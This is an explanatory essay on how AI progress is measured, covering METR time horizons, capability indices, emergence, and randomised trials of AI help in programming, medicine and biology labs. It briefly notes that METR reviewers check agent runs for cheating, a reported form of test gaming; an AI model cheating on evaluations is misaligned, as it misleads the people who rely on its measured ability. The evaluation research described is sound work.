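Faulty questions distort trends in benchmark scores near the top of the scale. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, tracks scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Guessing would score 25%, and around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the usable range is 25% to about 93.5%. When the scores are rescaled to this range, the last two gains are each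 about 0.4 in log-odds. Without rescaling, they are each about 0.2, so progress looks half as fast.

### METR's time horizon

A trend on one benchmark ends when the benchmark is saturated, and scores on its replacement aren't comparable. METR, which ran the study of software maintainers, gets round this by grading tasks according to how long they take people. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, at which the model succeeds at a given rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

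1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a program can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228 of them.
2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours.) For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
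3. An agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
4. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. The task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80% are the model's 50% and 80% horizons.

A logistic curve is a straight line in log-odds. If t is the time a task takes a person and H is the 50% horizon, then

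log-odds of success = β × ln(H / t)

where β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's first estimates for GPT-5, which the forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, passed on, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two readings imply a β of about 0.8, and the curve then predicts that GPT-5 would succeed on 39% of four-hour tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. METR compares agents with a skilled newcomer, such as a freelancer on the first day of a contract. An employee who already knows the project would often be quicker, so a "two-hour" task may take that employee less than two hours.

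Finally, METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the method in 2025, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. METR (2026) repeated the calculation with more tasks, and the answer depended strongly on the starting date:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
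|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The choice of tasks mattered too. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131. METR says it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks, and thinks the new ones probably differ somewhat in difficulty.

The latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays its main figures from The Information: recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon, meaning the length of task models can finish, is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

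Suppose a forecaster takes 40 hours as today's 50% horizon and wants to know when it will reach 160 hours, a working month. That requires two doublings, which would take about seven months at the recent pace and 13 at the pace since 2019. If she wants 80% success instead, and today's 80% horizon is a fifth as long, at eight hours, she needs 4.3 doublings, which would take about 16 months at the recent pace and 28 at the pace since 2019.

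So far the faster trend has been more accurate. In April 2026 Lee calculated that a doubling time of six or seven months would produce week-long tasks some time in 2027. Astra reached that length in 2026. *Think Fast*, a project that measured time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning, underestimated progress by more. Using data up to April 2026, it projected that these horizons would pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Within months, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes.

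### Running out of hard tasks

A time horizon estimate becomes very uncertain when the model can do nearly everything on the test. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent rate. To set an upper limit, METR needs tasks long enough that the model usually fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones available. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

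METR later noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few good programmers can leave their jobs for a month to do it. The January version had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. The November update has longer tasks, but most of its human times are also estimates, so Astra's "working week" is considerably less certain than GPT-5's two hours.

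Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that the people METR timed were too few, and too much like METR's own staff, for us to learn much from the chart. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human times could matter. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. That makes sense because if every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the slope of the line stays the same.

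An error that changes with task length would distort the measured growth rate. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons would seem to grow more slowly than they do. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this without more data from METR. The present evidence for how fast horizons are growing is stronger than the evidence for how long they are.

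### Toby Ord's constant failure rate

METR's curve describes how success falls with task length but doesn't explain why. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed an explanation in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then falls like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample. If it completes half of all two-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of four-hour tasks and an eighth of six-hour tasks:

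chance of success = 0.5^(t / H)

The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or roughly a third, because 0.5^0.32 is 0.80. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

METR's measurements show a much larger gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives both horizons for Claude Opus 4.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the 80% horizon for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose 50% horizon was around 16 hours.

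| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon under Ord's model | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 h | about 5 h | 3 h 6 min |

The measured 80% horizons are a fifth to an eleventh of the 50% horizons. The most likely reason is that tasks of equal length aren't equally hard for the model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With an even chance of success on every task, all six attempts would have had the same result on only about 3% of them.

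Mixing easy and hard tasks widens the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, even if Ord is right about each kind. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 20 hours on the half of tasks that suit it and one hour on the other half. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is 3 hours 14 minutes and its 80% horizon is 41 minutes, a ratio of almost five. Other factors could also widen the gap. An agent that has got through the first hour may have understood the problem and be less likely to fail in the second, and a few broken short tasks would lower the measured 80% horizon.

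If failures came at a constant rate, the bakery's accountant could make the agent safer by giving it shorter jobs. If they depend mostly on the kind of task, shorter jobs will help less, and she might be able to trust it with some long ones. She also can't use either curve to decide what she could safely leave unchecked. For GPT-5, the 99% horizon is two minutes by Ord's formula and 30 seconds by METR's curve. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result.

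### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons come from one family of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group that tested Astra on the Erdős conjectures, combines dozens of benchmarks into a single scale. It uses a version of item response theory, the method from educational testing described earlier. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the known scores:

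expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models tested on both benchmarks, much as a rating system compares chess players who have never played each other. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On a hypothetical benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a gain of 15 points would add 1.5 to the log-odds, the same as one generation in the earlier table.

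Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. A year's progress of 14 or 15 points would mean about three doublings, or one every four months, which is close to METR's figure. The rule comes from the same models that METR measured, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Both measures suggest that progress has sped up since 2024. Epoch found in late 2025 that the best score had been rising by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time of METR's horizon at 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem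 before answering. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January figures, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets, because companies could then expand it only as fast as they expanded everything else. The slowdown had not come by November, when the doubling time was 3.6 months.

It is much less clear whether progress has accelerated further since late 2025. METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and found that the company's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but stressed that this share was uncertain. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских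 задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch's 14 points a year since late 2024.

The Anthropic result depends partly on models that nobody outside the company can test. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in pace before or after, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.) dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph several ways and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and that economists can explain much of the acceleration by higher spending. Outsiders can't settle the matter because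 Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, a complaint made in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

A more basic difficulty, which Lewis (2026) raises in *General capability*, is that nobody knows whether a point on a capability index is the same amount of ability at 130 as at 150, whereas a degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature. A higher score is decent evidence that one model is better than another, but not of how much better, so progress that looks "twice as fast" may reflect the scale more than the models. Time horizons have the same problem. Growth from 2 hours to 4 and from 20 to 40 both count as one doubling, but which is the bigger advance depends on what a person wants done.

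Lewis's argument is a good reason to distrust sweeping statements about acceleration, but it is a weaker objection to narrow forecasts. To predict when a model will pass 90% on a particular tax test, a forecaster needs a scale on which past scores have moved steadily, not a true measure of ability. She can later check whether the prediction was right.

### Predicting a task from training

Developers can predict a new model's training loss very precisely before they train it. Training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and it falls along a smooth curve as computing power grows. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes accurately predicting the model's final loss from smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But customers care more about how often a model succeeds at tasks such as preparing tax returns, and nobody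 has an equally dependable way to predict that from its loss.

For a time, many researchers thought such predictions might be impossible in principle. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, scores stayed close to zero as models grew and then improved abruptly, so no one could have predicted the jump from the smaller models' scores.

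Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came mostly from the scoring. Take a sum with a five-digit answer that counts only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and the digits are independent, its score is p⁵:

| Each digit right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
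| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 98% | 90% |

Accuracy on each digit of an arithmetic answer improves steadily across successive models, while the score for getting the whole answer right stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities on one large collection of tests appeared under two harsh scoring rules. When they gave partial credit, or used enough questions to detect very low success rates, most of the jumps became smooth curves.

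They were largely right about the cause, but the jump can still matter to users. A business that needs complete returns could see an agent go from useless to useful within a model generation or two. It helps to find a measure that improves earlier, such as the share of correct fields, and work out what it implies for the complete return.

Predicting how task performance changes with scale is hard to do reliably. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that performance followed a clean, predictable line in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the set-up could change the trend completely. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), a paper from Apple researchers, reports more encouraging results. It predicts accuracy directly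 from the training budget, without first predicting the loss, and does well on several popular benchmarks for models with up to 17 billion parameters, as long as the ratio of training text to model size stays fixed.

The two findings are compatible, since a developer who controls the whole training process can predict performance more easily than an outsider who compares models from different companies. Neither finding covers the most recent gains well, because a curve fitted to the initial training gives little information about what reinforcement learning and better tools add afterwards.

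### Marcus's objections to the METR chart

Many people have read METR's chart as a measure of progress towards AI that can do any job. Gary Marcus objected to this reading in May 2026, when METR's result for Mythos Preview caused alarm online. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he accepts that Mythos is very good at programming compared with earlier models, but denies that the chart shows much else.

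One objection to METR's time horizons is that a model can have a 16-hour horizon while failing half the time on tasks of that length. METR answers that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. That is a reasonable guess for 90%. There is almost no data at 99%, so anyone who needs an agent that nearly always works must extrapolate both to later models and to a success rate that METR hasn't measured.

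Marcus also points out that the tasks are all software. METR had examined other areas, such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). It found similar exponential growth but horizons of very different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. The data in many of the areas it examined are weaker, but the finding suggests that programming is not the only skill improving and that a 16-hour horizon in software does not imply a 16-hour horizon in accountancy.

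Even within software and research, models do worse on messy tasks. Witkin notes that in METR's original study no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks. METR's November update includes work that calls for judgement, and the results partly support Marcus's view. Models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score, and the staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. However, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, where a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. The weakness also shows in companies' own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks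 at only 46%.

He also argues that recent gains came largely from tools, such as programs that run and check code, rather than from larger models. The difference matters to forecasters because tools that check answers help most where answers can be checked, and gains from adding them may run out before gains from training do. It has no bearing on customers, who buy the model and its tools together.

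The last objection, that the doubling must eventually stop, applies to every trend in this section. Marcus calls ignoring this the "trillion pound baby" fallacy, because a baby that doubles its weight in four months won't keep doubling at that rate until adulthood. Chips, electricity or training methods could all become limits. METR considered fitting a curve that levels off, but it saw no sign of slowing in the data, and without one, tiny changes in the early points produce very different ceilings. Marcus is certainly right, but we know roughly how much adults weigh and don't know where AI will level off, so forecasters can't use his argument to judge whether the slowdown will come next year or after ten more doublings. They can reasonably extend the trend by one or two doublings and widen their range quickly after that.

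## Controlled trials with people

Benchmarks and time horizons measure a model working alone, but most people who use AI work alongside it. A randomised controlled trial measures how much the model affects their work. Researchers randomly choose which people or tasks get AI help, then compare the results. These experiments are also called human uplift studies (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*).

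A benchmark has no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether people do better with an AI tool than without it. A tax agent that gets 85% of returns right would be a poor purchase for owners who already get 90% right with ordinary software, but an excellent one for owners who get 50% right. Owners might also make the results worse by uploading the wrong receipts or overruling the agent when it is correct.

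The agent has to be assigned at random because people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. If the best-organised owners are the first to buy it, their returns will contain fewer mistakes even if the agent is useless. A coin flip splits organised and disorganised owners roughly evenly between the two groups.

### Experienced programmers were slower with AI

Early trials suggested that AI makes programmers much faster. One found a 56% speed-up, but its task was to write a very basic web server, and models have seen a lot of similar code in training. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) instead tested AI on programmers' own work.

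The METR team recruited 16 developers who had spent an average of five years on large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, which took two hours on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Almost nobody had expected this. The table applies each estimate to a task that takes two hours without AI:

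| Estimate | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 1 h 13 min |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 1 h 14 min |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 1 h 31 min |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 1 h 36 min |
| Measured | 2 h 23 min (2 h 2 min to 2 h 47 min) |

Even just after doing the work, the developers thought AI had saved them a fifth of their time. Their forecasts of how long each task would take were fairly informative, so their misjudgment was specific to AI. This is a good reason to be wary of surveys that ask people how much AI helps them. In one such survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

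Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: excessive optimism about AI, the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, the size of those projects, unreliable AI output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. Several of these wouldn't apply to somebody starting a small program from scratch, and the team says AI might speed up that kind of work a lot.

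Sixteen people is a small sample, and by chance the tasks assigned to AI were slightly harder. Tasks took 34% longer with AI before the researchers adjusted for difficulty, and 19% longer after. A reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, assumes that AI's effect varies between settings as much as effects in medicine and economics do. Under that assumption, a repeat trial could find that tasks take anywhere from 55% less time with AI to 193% more. This range depends heavily on the comparison with other fields, but it is still a good reason not to apply the 19% to programmers in general.

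### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) estimated that these ten now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and that the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals are consistent with AI having no effect.

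The team considers even these estimates unreliable, because by then many developers refused to work without AI. Some wouldn't join a trial in which they couldn't use it for half of their tasks. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

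Holding back tasks like these can hide most of the benefit. A developer might have ten tasks that would each take her ten hours without AI. If AI cuts seven of them to 9.6 hours each and the other three to one hour each, it saves her about 30 of the 100 hours. If she doesn't submit those three, the measured saving will be 4%, the same as METR's figure for its new recruits.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Some developers abandoned tasks when the coin flip ruled out AI, and others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, and the missing tasks make that likely, but any figure for the difference would be a guess. The slowdown of early 2025 had probably disappeared by the end of the year, at least for the developers who came back.

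One solution is to give everybody AI but vary which model they get. In a pilot reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. They were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, and the pilot covered only one task.

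### Medical advice for the public

A programmer can run a piece of code to see whether it works. Somebody with a sudden headache who asks a chatbot about it has no such check. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied this situation with 1,298 adults in the UK. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

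Each participant read one or two of ten invented cases, such as a student who gets a severe headache at the cinema. They chose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Participants were randomly assigned to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

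When given the full cases directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using AI, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the people using AI named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

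The transcripts show that the right answer was lost at two points. The table shows how often each model named a relevant condition when it had the whole case and when it had only what a participant told it.

| Model | Given the whole case | Talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The success rate fell by about 26 percentage points because the right condition never came up in the conversation, and by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

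People often left out symptoms, which explains part of the first loss. Of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 began with incomplete information, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. A doctor would have asked for the missing information. The models' advice also varied unpredictably with wording. Two participants described the same kind of brain haemorrhage to the model in very similar terms, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

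Most of the models' suggestions were irrelevant, so the second loss can't be blamed simply on people ignoring good advice. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were relevant, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. They had no expert to help them tell which suggestions were right. The scoring may also exaggerate the gap, because an answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition. This favours long lists, and participants named only 1.3 conditions on average.

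Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants would have revealed the problem. Medical exam questions did not reveal it, since in several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about the relevant conditions while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. They also replaced the participants with another AI model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their results didn't predict which cases real people would find difficult.

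This is a problem for several of the benchmarks described earlier. DAPLab's tax test, for example, uses a simulated taxpayer, who may explain things more clearly than the bakery's owner would. The medical trial was partly artificial too, because participants received £2.25 to imagine that they were ill. People with real symptoms might panic, or they might take more care over their questions.

### Clinics in Kenya

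Trained staff should be better than the public at recognising a good suggestion. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested this with real patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Much of Kenya's primary care comes from clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of these officers to use a tool called AI Consult and another 51 to work without it. The tool runs GPT-4o inside the clinics' record system, reads the officer's notes and warns of likely mistakes.

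Between April and July 2025 the researchers enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was whether treatment had failed within 14 days, as judged by an expert panel. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had AI, and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers didn't.

But the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, officers with AI saw 1,088 patients and those without saw 401, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. After the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Before the adjustment, the result had been slightly worse with AI. The tool may have prevented a few failures per thousand patients, or none. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest effect on rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

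The trial did find a benefit in the quality of care as recorded in the notes. Reviewers read the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high with AI (interval 1.25 to 2.34). The result for diagnoses was almost the same. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) had covered nearly 40,000 visits in the same network. Agweyu and colleagues report that the tool in that earlier study, which was almost identical to theirs, reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment. NIHR Birmingham BRC, one of the institutions involved, published a summary that describes this evidence fairly, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). But a tool that prompts officers to write fuller notes could also make the same decisions look better to a reviewer.

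Here too, officers often did not fully follow good advice. Experts looked at 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. The experts thought the officer's response was unjustified 72% of the time.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Governments worry that AI could help untrained people make biological weapons, and language models already outperform many experts on written biology tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on a series of tasks for eight weeks. Of these, 77 could use leading AI models and the internet, and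 76 could use only the internet.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but with only nine successes in total, this estimate is very imprecise (interval 0.24 to 2.62). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. When the researchers later pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62).

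The results therefore don't rule out a modest benefit, or even some harm, but they are much stronger evidence against a dramatic benefit. Even if AI had multiplied the 6.6% success rate by 2.62, the top of the range, about 83% of the novices would still have failed.

Beginners benefit more when the work stays on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. Many experts had expected a larger effect in the laboratory as well, according to the trial team's own summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

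Unlike METR's programmers, the novices who had AI became less convinced between the second week and the eighth that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

### When people lose good advice and when they follow it

In the medical trial, the models alone did better than the people who used them. Bean and colleagues mention an experiment that showed the same pattern among specialists. Radiologists with AI read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, and both groups did worse than the AI alone.

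But people sometimes follow AI's suggestions. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. At each decision point, the agent favoured one of two reasonable options, secretly chosen by coin flip. On the analytical decisions, the specialists chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They let the agent settle most of the analysis, though following it wasn't a mistake because both options were defensible.

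The difference may be due to who did the work. The specialists' agent carried out the analysis itself, so accepting its choice was easy. The medical participants had to describe a case from memory or notes, sort through several suggestions and write their own answer, and they could lose information at each step. If the same is true of taxes, the bakery's owner would do better to upload all her receipts than to describe them to a chatbot.

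The trials also differ in how much room AI had to help. METR's programmers knew their projects so well that a tool could add little. In Nairobi, treatment succeeded for about 98% of patients without AI, and the clinics already ran regular audits. A clinic with lower standards might benefit more from the same tool, or its staff might be even less likely to act on the warnings.

### Do the results expire with the models?

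The obvious objection to all this evidence is that the models are old. A trial can take two years or more from planning to final results, and the Center for Global Development points out that by then the model may no longer be available. METR published its first developer trial within about a month of collecting the last data. The medical trial took 16 months, and by the time it appeared in February 2026, GPT-4o was far behind the best models.

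Faster trials would help, but they are hard to organise. In a post for METR (2026), one of the biology trial's senior authors says that companies released four new leading models while the trial ran. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year. The author proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that companies rely on in between.

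The usual reply to the objection is that the reason a model failed to help still applies after the model is out of date, but the strength of this reply depends on what the reason is.

The argument is strongest for the Kenyan trial. Most of the tool's serious warnings were already sound, and officers often didn't act on them fully. A better model might write more persuasive warnings, but it couldn't do much about busy officers ignoring them, and it couldn't lower a 2% failure rate by much.

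The reply is only partly right for the medical trial. Patients will still not know which symptoms matter, though a newer model could get round this by questioning them as a doctor does. It could also reduce the second loss by suggesting fewer wrong conditions. Bean and colleagues think it unclear whether better models will help real users or only widen the gap between the medical knowledge the models contain and what people get from them. Later researchers can at least repeat the trial's two measurements.

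METR's follow-up suggests that the programmers' slowdown was largely temporary. Unreliable model output was probably one of the causes, and models have since become more reliable at programming.

The biology trial's results are the most out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the transcripts and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave better advice on the same problems. Many people had attributed the novices' failures to a lack of hands-on skill, which no chatbot could supply, but bad advice was also part of the barrier, and that part has shrunk. The transcripts can't show how many novices would succeed with today's models, so the 5.2% success rate is a poor basis for reassurance at the end of 2026. The 6.6% success rate with only the internet is still useful, because researchers had disagreed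 about how much novices could do without AI.

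## Evidence from systems in use

Evidence from ordinary use arrives much faster than evidence from trials. A company that logs what people ask an agent to do can see within weeks how a new model performs on a huge number of real tasks. But these records have no control group, and people choose which tasks to hand over, so a success rate from ordinary use is harder to interpret than one from a trial.

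### What tests leave out

Suppose that one small firm in 1,000 has an unusual circumstance, such as an owner who died halfway through the year, that makes the tax agent fail badly. A test on 200 firms has only an 18% chance of including at least one such firm. If 100,000 firms use the agent, about 100 will run into the problem in the first year. The largest AI products reveal much rarer failures. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reports that OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users. If each user makes one request a week, a failure that occurs once in a million requests will happen about 1,000 times a week.

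Real requests are also vaguer than the task descriptions in most benchmarks. The bakery's owner might write "do the van like last year" and forget that she changed accountants in the spring.

A company may have to pay for its AI system's mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. Such an error would be one wrong answer among many on a benchmark, but it gives a company reason to check the chatbot's answers, insure against mistakes or switch it off. Even a 99% success rate won't help much if nobody will accept responsibility for the remaining errors.

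Using an AI system also reveals parts of the job that the tax benchmark left out. The bakery's accountant chases missing invoices, talks the owner out of doubtful deductions and answers letters that the tax office sends two years later. The owner may notice these tasks only after she has stopped paying the accountant to do them.

### OpenAI's records of its own research

The most detailed records of agents at work come from AI companies, whose researchers use agents to help build the next models. In November 2026 OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

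The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

| Task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
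| Writing inference code, which runs finished models for users | 25% |

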